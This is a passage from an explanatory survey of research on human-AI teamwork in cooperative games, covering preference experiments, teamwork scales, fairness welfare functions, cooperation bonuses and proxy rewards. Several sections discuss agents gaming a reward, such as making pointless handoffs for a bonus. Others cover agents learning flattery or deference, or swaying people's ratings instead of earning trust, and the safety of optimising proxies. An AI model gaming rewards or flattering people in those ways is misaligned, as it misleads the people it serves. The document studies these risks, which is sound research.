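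The second experiment tested one policy with 116 people under three conditions. In the first, people chose the agent's settings for onions and for dishes, with the dish setting covering both filling and delivering them. In the second, they could see the settings but not change them, and in the third, the settings were hidden. Each person played three rounds of each condition in two kitchens and earned a bonus for every soup. After each round, they rated the agent on a 21-point scale. The table shows how ratings in the first two conditions differed from those in the hidden-settings condition at the same score, and how ratings changed with the score. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

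| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39* | +0.18* |
| Person chooses the settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more unit of score | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Most of the gain in predictability came from seeing the agent's settings. Being able to choose them raised enjoyment about as much as 1.1 extra soups would, assuming a unit of score is one soup, as in the first experiment. People also rated the agent as more effective at the same score when they could choose its settings, so their judgment of how effective a partner is partly reflects how much say they have.

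For a tenth round in each kitchen, people could pick any of the three partners. A statistical model that adjusted for the scores predicted that most people would pick the controllable partner in every kitchen.

People didn't always choose the settings that produced the most soup. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability. But after three rounds of choosing, many people may not have known which settings scored best. Encouraging one job and discouraging the other also divides the work, which people may like for its own sake.

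### Warmth and competence

People also judge what a partner intends. Psychologists call the impression that someone's goals agree with one's own "warmth", and distinguish it from "competence", the impression that someone can achieve their goals. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested how both affect which partner people choose in a game called Coins.

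Coins is a mixed-motive game in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. Both do best if each collects only their own colour, though taking every coin is tempting. The researchers trained selfish agents, which aimed for their own reward, and prosocial agents, which aimed for an equal split. They also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its chosen actions. People rated the prosocial agents as warmer than the selfish ones, and the unaltered agents as more competent than the clumsy ones.

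The first two studies measured stated preference by asking people which of two agents they preferred. The third measured revealed preference by letting people choose, after one round with an agent, whether to play the next round with it or alone. In the second and third studies, the researchers added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. The last two columns show how much of the variation in preferences the person's score and their impressions of the agent could explain, on a scale from 0 to 1.

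| People | What they chose | Score | Warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | The agent they preferred | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| 99 | The agent they preferred, without losses | 0.214 | 0.499 |
| 301 | To play again with the agent or alone | 0.101 | 0.243 |

In the third study, each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of playing again by 2.1. A person with a 50% chance of choosing an agent would have about a 68% chance if it seemed one point warmer. We would expect some agreement between impressions and preferences because they come from the same person. But the agents' training changed how warm they seemed, and in the first two studies people preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones.

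Unexpectedly, people favoured agents that seemed less competent in the first two studies, and competence made no significant difference to whether they played again. The game's payoffs may explain this preference, because a skilled selfish player takes more of the other player's coins. Consistent with this, people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one.

With a fully shared reward, no agent can gain points at its partner's expense, so applying these results there calls for caution. The finding on competence seems least likely to carry over. In Attig and colleagues' Hanabi games, where the score is shared, the more competent people found a partner, the more they felt like a team with it. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 across the three partners, compared with 0.45 to 0.59 for warmth. Competence clearly counted in the partner's favour, although feeling like a team with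 a partner isn't the same as choosing it.

### Questionnaires for teamwork

Attig and colleagues collected these ratings while testing two new questionnaires. One, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, measures how well a partner cooperated in one interaction. It is based on a theory that a good partner shows its intentions, accepts guidance and behaves reliably, among other things. The researchers wrote 15 statements and dropped one that fitted poorly. The remaining 14 cover whether the partner was predictable, made its intentions clear, could be influenced, used information it received and tried to solve problems.

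The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the feeling of being a team. Three concern the team ("The agent and I supported each other"), three the person's own contribution and three the partner's. Both scales run from 1 to 6. The averages from the Hanabi games were as follows:

| | Person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
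| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: one's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The gap between Rainbow and the other two partners was large. The gap between the human partners and Piers was small for cooperativity and not significant for teaming overall. This smaller gap may also reflect what participants knew, because just before they answered, the researchers told them whether they had played with a person or a program.

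People rated their own contribution almost equally high with every partner. They may think well of themselves, though Attig and colleagues note that Hanabi also gives players little choice about whether to contribute. In the Hanabi games, people's answers to the three statements about their own contribution agreed poorly with each other, so researchers shouldn't use these statements to judge whether a person did their share.

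The researchers also tested both scales with 182 people who checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and the cooperativity scale with 133 drivers who used a route planner for electric cars. Answers to the cooperativity statements were highly consistent in every test, but they could still measure something other than cooperativity. With human partners in Hanabi, perceived cooperativity had a correlation of 0.84 with perceived competence, so the two shared about 71% of their variation.

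Attig and colleagues have not yet shown that the scales separate good teamwork from a good result. Their Hanabi test didn't hold the score constant, and they leave the link with task performance to later studies. Rainbow's low ratings could reflect how it played, how the games ended or both. A better test would use partners with similar scores, such as SmartBot and Other-Play in the earlier Hanabi experiment. Researchers could also have people rate the same agent after lucky and unlucky deals. If the ratings were higher after lucky deals, the scales would be measuring the result as well as the teamwork.

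### When one quality costs another

The qualities people want in a partner can conflict even when everyone wants a high score. An agent that adapts its route to its partner is harder to predict than one that always takes the same route around the counter. Anticipating a need means acting before anybody asks, which can conflict with following instructions.

Suppose a person tells an agent to leave the dishes alone, but then gets stuck on the far side of the kitchen when a soup is ready. If the agent serves it, the team gains a soup but the agent breaks its instructions. McDonald and Gonzalez's results suggest that the person might not think better of the agent for it. When people chose the settings, each extra unit of score went with a 0.64 higher effectiveness rating for the agent, and each extra step in its rating for following the settings went with a 0.73 higher one. If these relationships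 are causal, one more soup wouldn't quite make up for seeming one step less obedient. They may not be causal, since someone who enjoyed a round might rate everything about the agent more generously.

An agent's warmth can also make people uncomfortable. Some of McKee and colleagues' participants felt guilty about taking points from agents that seemed too nice, and one tried to take fewer points as a result.

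### Is being liked a good test?

If people rate obedient partners more highly, training agents for high ratings may produce agents that defer when they should object. People may also favour a partner that flatters them. None of these experiments included an agent designed to flatter, but they do show that ratings can depend on more than results. People found an agent more effective when they controlled it, even though the score was the same. They also liked a prosocial agent that they could exploit. McKee and colleagues suggest that preference might be a useful training objective, but acknowledge the usual risk of optimising a proxy. They also say that measuring preference does not solve the alignment of AI with human values.

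The main reply is that whether people choose a partner and keep using it is an outcome in its own right. McKee and colleagues treat partner choice as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI system, and value it because it lets people refuse. An agent can add points only in games where people use it. If an agent adds 20 points per game but people use it in only a quarter of their games, it adds an average of 5 points across all games. That is less than the 7.5 points from an agent that adds 10 per game and that people use in three quarters of their games.

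This reply is convincing when the person who chooses the partner also bears the consequences. A player who gives up a few soups for a more pleasant game has made a reasonable choice. A nurse in a search-and-rescue team has less freedom to make that choice, because the victims bear the consequences if she chooses a slow partner she likes. Her preference still matters, since she may ignore a partner she can't stand, but researchers would have to measure the rescues separately.

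The timing of the choice also matters. Participants in McKee and colleagues' study chose after a single one-minute round, when a deferential agent may still seem ideal. To find out whether participants would keep that agent, researchers would have to offer the same choice again after weeks of use, when participants have had time to notice what it fails to do.

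## Changing the objective to include what the score omits

When a team's reward counts only soup, training favors fairer, clearer or more responsive behavior only if that behavior also produces more soup. Designers who want these qualities can add them to the objective, but they first have to express each one as a number.

### Fair shares

Suppose a team of agents serves two people, and the designer can measure how much each person benefits. One joint policy gives them returns of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. Which is better depends on how the designer combines the two numbers:

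| Returns | Sum | Minimum | Product | Generalised Gini (weights 1/2 and 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2.75 |
| 5 and 4 | 9 | 4 | 20 | 3.25 |

Economists call a function that combines people's returns into one number a social welfare function. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) calls such a function fair if it meets three conditions. Impartiality means that swapping two people's returns changes nothing, so 9 and 1 is as good as 1 and 9. Equity means that moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Efficiency means that a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody is an improvement.

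The sum fails the equity condition, because moving points from one person to the other leaves it unchanged. The minimum fails the efficiency condition, because returns of 9 and 1 have the same minimum as returns of 1 and 1. The generalised Gini function meets all three conditions:

$$G_w(u)=\sum_{k}w_k\,u_k^{\uparrow},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>0$$

Here $u^{\uparrow}$ lists the returns from smallest to largest, so the worst-off person's return has the largest weight. The weights determine how strongly the function favours equality. If a point for the better-off person counts $w$ times as much as a point for the worse-off one, returns of 5 and 4 score higher than returns of 9 and 1 only when $4+5w>1+9w$, that is, when $w<0.75$.

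In their experiments, Zimmer and colleagues halved the weight from each person to the next better-off one. With ten people, a point for the worst-off counts 512 times as much as a point for the best-off. They also tried a function close to the product, but it can't handle negative returns, so they couldn't use it on two of their three main tasks.

Agents that learn directly from a welfare function can have trouble telling whether a poor result comes from their own actions or other agents'. Zimmer and colleagues therefore gave each agent two policies. The self-oriented policy learns to raise the return of the people the agent serves. The team-oriented policy learns from the welfare function, and its inputs include the self-oriented policy's suggested action and the neighbours' estimated returns. At the start of training, agents always follow the self-oriented policy, so that they learn to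 obtain rewards before they learn to share them. The chance of using that policy then falls steadily to zero by the halfway point.

The test was a game in which ten characters collect resources and become larger and faster with each one, so early leaders tend to get further ahead. Agents with two policies collected more in total and shared it more equally than agents with one policy that learned from the welfare function. With the Gini function, they also did better on both measures than FEN, an earlier method for learning fair behaviour.

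Fairness didn't always reduce the total. In a simulated grid of nine traffic lights, agents that each minimised the waiting time at their own junction did worse overall than a well-chosen fixed timetable, while the two-policy agents had the shortest waits. But equality alone is a poor goal, as a third task showed, in which 16 computers shared a network. Giving every computer the same fixed bandwidth produced the most equal result, but most of the learning methods achieved more total bandwidth.

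Zimmer and colleagues apply the welfare function to expected returns, which average over many games. Suppose a two-person team tosses a coin before each game to decide who gets 10 points and who gets none. Each person's expected return is 5, so the team counts as perfectly fair, even though one person gets nothing each time they play.

A bigger obstacle in Overcooked is that the team reward doesn't separate individual returns. Each cook receives 60 points in both the solo kitchen and the passing kitchen, so a welfare function ranks the two equally. The designer has to measure something else for each cook, such as effort, and the choice of measure can determine which kitchen ranks higher.

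The designer could count interactions. In the solo kitchen, A needs 27 interactions to make three soups and B needs none. In the passing kitchen, A still needs 27, because it picks up the onions from the counter instead of the dispenser, and B adds 18. If interactions count as contributions, the passing kitchen ranks higher, but agents could also improve their ranking by moving dishes around for no reason. The solo kitchen ranks higher if interactions count as a burden, because B does less and A does the same amount. If the burden is measured in steps walked instead, the passing kitchen could rank higher, since passing saves A a trip for each onion.

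### Paying for cooperation

Instead of dividing benefits or effort, a designer can pay the team for working together. Biswas and colleagues did this with their count of constructive interdependences, which are mostly useful handoffs:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+0.3\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus can make one joint policy worth more than another with the same score. If each handoff adds 1 to the count and each soup earns 20 points, the nine onion handoffs in the passing kitchen raise its total to 62.7, while the solo kitchen stays at 60.

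The researchers trained Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy and Hidden-Utility Self-Play agents for 5 million steps with and without the bonus. Constructive interdependence rose throughout training for all three methods with the bonus, but the count hardly changed without it. Task reward was about the same in both cases.

Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and report only training curves. The curves show that agents can learn to raise the count without serving less soup, but not whether people find the agents more helpful or whether the agents accept more of a person's offers. An agent could earn the bonus solely by leaving onions for its partner to pick up, and still walk past every onion its partner offers.

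Agents could also learn to make needless handoffs. The definition of constructive interdependence limits this, because an object has to end up in a served soup and can't go back and forth. If only handoffs of objects count, two cooks can make at most five per soup: three onions, an empty dish and a full one. The bonus is then at most 1.5 points for each 20-point soup, too little to justify giving up a soup.

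But the bonus is large enough to reward some wasted time. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a 20-point soup by one step reduces its value by about 1%, or 0.2 points. A pointless handoff that delays only that soup by one step earns 0.3 points, so it still increases the total return. The bonus also favours handoffs over arrangements that may be just as fast, such as each cook filling its own pot.

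### Practice partners with other aims

People may also want something that the game doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Distant Tomato, a kitchen where the team can serve soups made of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make onion soup, and the final agent never practised with a partner who preferred tomatoes. When a person put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and made a mixed soup that was worth nothing.

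Hidden-Utility Self-Play, or HSP, adds partners with preferences of their own to the practice population. Each of these partners has a hidden reward

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2)$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened, such as somebody picking up a dish or serving a soup, and $w_k$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. For example, a partner with a weight of 10 for putting tomatoes in a pot and 0 for everything else cares only about tomatoes.

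Training then has four steps:

1. The program draws many sets of weights at random.
2. For each set, it trains a pair of agents together. One maximises the hidden reward and the other maximises the ordinary task reward.
3. It counts how often each event happens in each pair's games and keeps the partners whose counts differ most. Many random weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and Yu and colleagues found that keeping the duplicates lowered scores in two of the three kitchens they checked.
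4. The final agent practises with the remaining partners and learns from the task reward. Half of its 36 practice partners have hidden rewards, and the other half come from maximum-entropy training on the task reward.

Yu and colleagues justify the approach with a proof that any fixed policy, meaning one that chooses actions from the current state alone, is an equilibrium strategy for some hidden reward. The proof allows any hidden reward, but the method uses only weighted sums of events the designer has listed. The proof also doesn't cover people who change their behaviour as they get to know the agent.

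The researchers recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. Participants first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, and they clearly favoured HSP. They then played for the highest score they could get. HSP scored about the same as the other agents in two simple kitchens and significantly higher in Counter Circuit. The averages from the two kitchens with tomatoes were as follows, with TrajDiv as a third population method:

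| | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: wrong ingredients the agent added to tomato pots | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Distant Tomato: tomatoes the agent added to tomato pots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Distant Tomato: score when people preferred onions | 343.7 | 325.1 | 334.7 | 340.3 |
| Many Orders: score | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |
| Many Orders: soups the agent took from the middle pot | 1.93 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 5.64 |

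HSP was the only agent that helped people finish a tomato soup, and it did about as well as the best alternative when people preferred onions. Its advantage was far larger with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, where it averaged 277.9 points and the other agents averaged between 15.6 and 23.3.

In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues found that HSP passed onions with people more often than the other agents did. Biswas and colleagues found that HSP responded poorly to people's offers, but the two results are compatible. In the latter study, HSP's teams also made more useful handoffs than Fictitious Co-Play or maximum-entropy teams, though all three made few.

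HSP changes the practice partners' reward functions but not the final agent's, so the agent learns to help with a partner's preference only when helping earns task reward. This works in Distant Tomato because tomato soup earns points. If a person instead wanted to keep the counters clear, and this had no effect on the number of soups, the agent would get no reward for helping.

### Rewarding what the person gains

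For an agent to help with a person's own goals, the designer has to put those goals in the agent's reward. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using Honor of Kings, a commercial game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five things they wanted from a game. Winning was among the top five, but a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score received more votes. The other three were taking part in team fights, having more highlights (such as defeating several opponents in quick succession) and collecting resources.

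The obvious method, adding a reward for the person's goals to the agent's own reward, worked badly. The agent followed a simulated human player around for the whole game, which helped with participation and highlights but made the team much less likely to win. Gao and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. The agent earned rewards for things the player would have achieved anyway, so it learned behaviour that didn't help.

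Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, rewards the agent for improving on a baseline. In the first stage, an existing agent called Wukong plays with the simulated human, and a network learns how well the human normally does from each situation. In the second stage, a copy of Wukong continues training. The human gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[G^H\mid s,a\big]-V_H^{\pi_0,\pi_H}(s)$$

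where $G^H$ is the human's total reward for their own goals from that point on, and $V_H^{\pi_0,\pi_H}(s)$ is what they would expect with the original agent. A second network estimates $\hat\Delta(s)$, the average gain from actions that help. The agent then learns from

$$A(s,a)+\alpha\big(\Delta(s,a)-\hat\Delta(s)\big)$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the action's usual advantage for winning the game and $\alpha=2$. Suppose a player would normally earn 10 points towards their goals from some moment on, and helpful actions raise this by 3 on average. An action that raises it to 14 has a gain of 4, so it adds $2\times(4-3)=2$ to the learning signal. Half of the training games include the simulated human. The rest have only agents, so that the copy doesn't forget how to win.

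The human gain resembles a difference reward, except that the comparison is with the original agent rather than an absent one. Subtracting $V_H$ and $\hat\Delta$ can't by itself explain why this method did better than simple addition, because both are baselines that leave the average update unchanged. Gao and colleagues say they also filter out actions with no positive gain, which would change the average update, but their pseudocode applies this filter only to the network that estimates $\hat\Delta$. If the policy update has no filter, the improvement must come from less noise or from other details of the training algorithm.

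Each of the 30 players then played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing whether these were Wukong or the new agents. Half of the players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%.

| | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, human gain | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
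| Participation | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players did better on all four of their own goals with the new agents and rated them much higher, even though they won fewer matches and each win paid an extra $2. The drop in wins could be due to chance. If players had each kind of teammate in half of their matches, the overall win rate fell 4.7 percentage points, from 43% to about 38%, with a standard error of about 4 points. But the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated games, so the new agents probably do lower it a little.

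The ratings may exaggerate the benefit, because participants read before playing that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. People who expect help may judge an agent that doesn't help them more harshly.

The researchers also used the same four goals for every player, so someone who cared only about winning would have received help they didn't want. Each team had just one human player. In one match, an agent left a monster for the player to defeat so the player could collect the resource. With two people on the team, only one could have collected it, and the designer would have needed a welfare function to decide which one.

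### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Handoffs, event weights and MVP scores are all proxies for what a person wants. Skalse and colleagues showed that when an agent can choose any stochastic policy, optimising a proxy almost always risks lowering the true reward.

Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Let $\mathcal F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is then a weighted sum of these visit counts:

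$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,\mathcal F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A policy's return is a sum of its visit counts weighted by the reward, so two rewards give two weighted sums. Unless the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant, some small change in the visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other. An agent that can choose its actions with any probabilities can make such a change. The problem remains even among policies that already do well on the proxy.

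For example, suppose a person values each soup at 20 points and each handoff at 1. One team always serves three soups without a handoff, and another averages 2.9 soups with nine handoffs. The first team has the higher score, 60 points to 58, but the person values the second team's result more, at 67 points to 60.

Limiting the agent to a few policies can help make an incomplete reward safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on that reward while being worth less to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic alone isn't safe, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. It takes some work to see which of these similar rewards is safe.

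The theorem shows that some change in behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but it doesn't establish how large the loss would be or whether training would find that change. It also concerns a single agent. A team that one program controls counts as a single agent, but cooks who randomise separately can't produce every mixture of joint actions, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to them.

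Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as doing worse than the base policy, a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Suppose the base policy is how ordinary pairs of people play, serving two soups with six handoffs, which is worth 46 points to the person in the example. An agent that trains on the score and serves three soups without a handoff is worth 60. This improves on ordinary play, so it isn't reward hacking by this definition, even though the team with nine handoffs would be better still. This definition is more useful to a designer who mainly wants to avoid making things worse.

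### Qualities that no step-by-step reward can express

Choosing a better proxy won't always solve the problem, because some goals can't be expressed exactly by a Markov reward, which can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For finite environments and policies that always take the same action in the same state, they prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

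One of their examples has two states with two possible actions in each. It works like a rule that a cook may work throughout a game or rest during either half, but not both, where all the permitted choices are equally good. Since working throughout is as good as resting only in the first half, working and resting must earn the same reward in the first half. By the same argument, they must earn the same reward in the second half. Resting in both halves then earns as much as the permitted choices, so no reward of this kind can rule it out.

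The designer can get around this in two ways. The first is to stop requiring that the permitted choices be equally good. If working earns 1 point per half and resting earns 0, the permitted choices earn 2, 1 and 1 points, and resting throughout earns 0. But the agent then learns to work all game. The second is to record in the state whether the cook has already rested, so that the reward can penalise a second rest directly.

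The result applies only to rewards that depend on a particular description of the state, and a richer description can make the missing task expressible. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given task and environment or determine that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that their impossibility results are counterexamples rather than general conditions, and looks for such conditions in three classes of task, including tasks with several objectives.

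Fairness between two people is a task with several objectives, and an ordinary reward can't always capture it. In the coin-tossing example, one policy gives the two people 10 and 0 points, and another gives them 0 and 10. Choosing between the policies by coin toss gives each person an expected return of 5, so the coin toss has a higher minimum expected return than either policy. But under any ordinary reward, the coin toss has an expected total equal to the average of the two policies' totals, which can't be higher than both. Zimmer and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the welfare function to the expected returns instead of rewarding fairness at each step.

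Many of the qualities that a score omits depend on more than the current state of the kitchen:

| Quality | What the reward has to take into account |
|---|---|
| Staying out of the partner's way | Where both cooks are and what they are doing now |
| Not handing back the same onion | Who held the onion earlier |
| Responding promptly to an offer | When the partner made the offer |
| Taking turns at a dull job | Who has done it so far |
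| Making intentions clear | What the partner thinks the agent will do |
| Being trustworthy in the partner's eyes | The partner's opinion of the agent |

The ordinary game state already contains the information needed for the first row. The next three rows need a record of the past. A designer can add this record to the state, but recording even which of two cooks last held each of ten onions multiplies the number of possible states by $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Biswas and colleagues' bonus needs a record like this to exclude objects that go back and forth.

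The last two rows depend on what the partner believes, and records of the kitchen don't contain that. A designer can ask people or train a model to predict their answers. The designer can include the prediction in the reward, but it is another proxy, and an agent may learn to influence it without becoming clearer or more trustworthy.

### Choosing the weights

Once a designer has measured a quality, its weight determines how much score it is worth. With a weight of 0.3 per handoff and 20 points per soup, one soup is worth about 67 handoffs. The mathematics can't establish whether that ratio is right. Weights from different studies aren't comparable either, because 0.3 multiplies a count of handoffs and the 2 in Honor of Kings multiplies a mixture of goals.

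Gao and colleagues chose their weight by trying several with the simulated human. Higher weights improved the human's results on their own goals but reduced the win rate, and very high ones reduced it so much that the MVP score fell too. A weight of 2 improved the human's results a lot and reduced the win rate only slightly. Real players rated this weight above no help at all, but they didn't try any others, so their ratings don't show whether 2 is better than 1 or 3.

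Another approach is to set a minimum for one quality and improve the other within that limit. Gao and colleagues tried something similar, with an agent that helps the player only while its estimated chance of winning is above a threshold. A higher threshold brought more wins and less help. A player may find a rule like "don't help me if we're losing" easier to judge than a weight of 2. The player can also set the weights directly, as in Behavior Shaping, although the designer still has to choose which weights to offer.

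### Reward or separate test

A designer can also leave a quality out of the reward and test for it after training, which makes the test result easier to interpret. If agents rewarded only for soup accept most of a person's offers, they didn't learn to do so just to pass the test. When the reward includes a bonus for accepting offers, a high acceptance rate may mean that the agents are responsive, or that they collect the bonus by picking up every onion they see, even though they put half of them down again.

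Designers can use a test only to choose among the agents that training produces. Biswas and colleagues paired four agents with people in Counter Circuit, and even the most responsive agent ignored most of what people offered it. When training never produces the desired behaviour, the designer has to change the reward or the practice partners.

Repeated testing also makes a test less reliable. Suppose ten equally good agents take a noisy test and the designer keeps the one with the highest result. On average, that result will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the agent's true level by chance. Testing the chosen agent again in new games corrects this error. Retesting doesn't help if the agent does well for the wrong reason, such as accepting onions it doesn't need, because it will do the same in the new games.

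A sensible compromise is to train on one measure and test on others. Biswas and colleagues rewarded constructive interdependence and then reported the same count, so their experiment can't show whether the agents became better partners. They could test this by pairing the new agents with the scripted cook that offers onions, and by asking people to rate them. Gao and colleagues came closer, because they trained on players' goals and also collected ratings that they didn't use in training. Skalse and colleagues recommend similar caution with rewards learned from data. They suggest using these rewards to help an agent learn, not as the full specification of what it should do, but add that their strict definition weakens the case for this.
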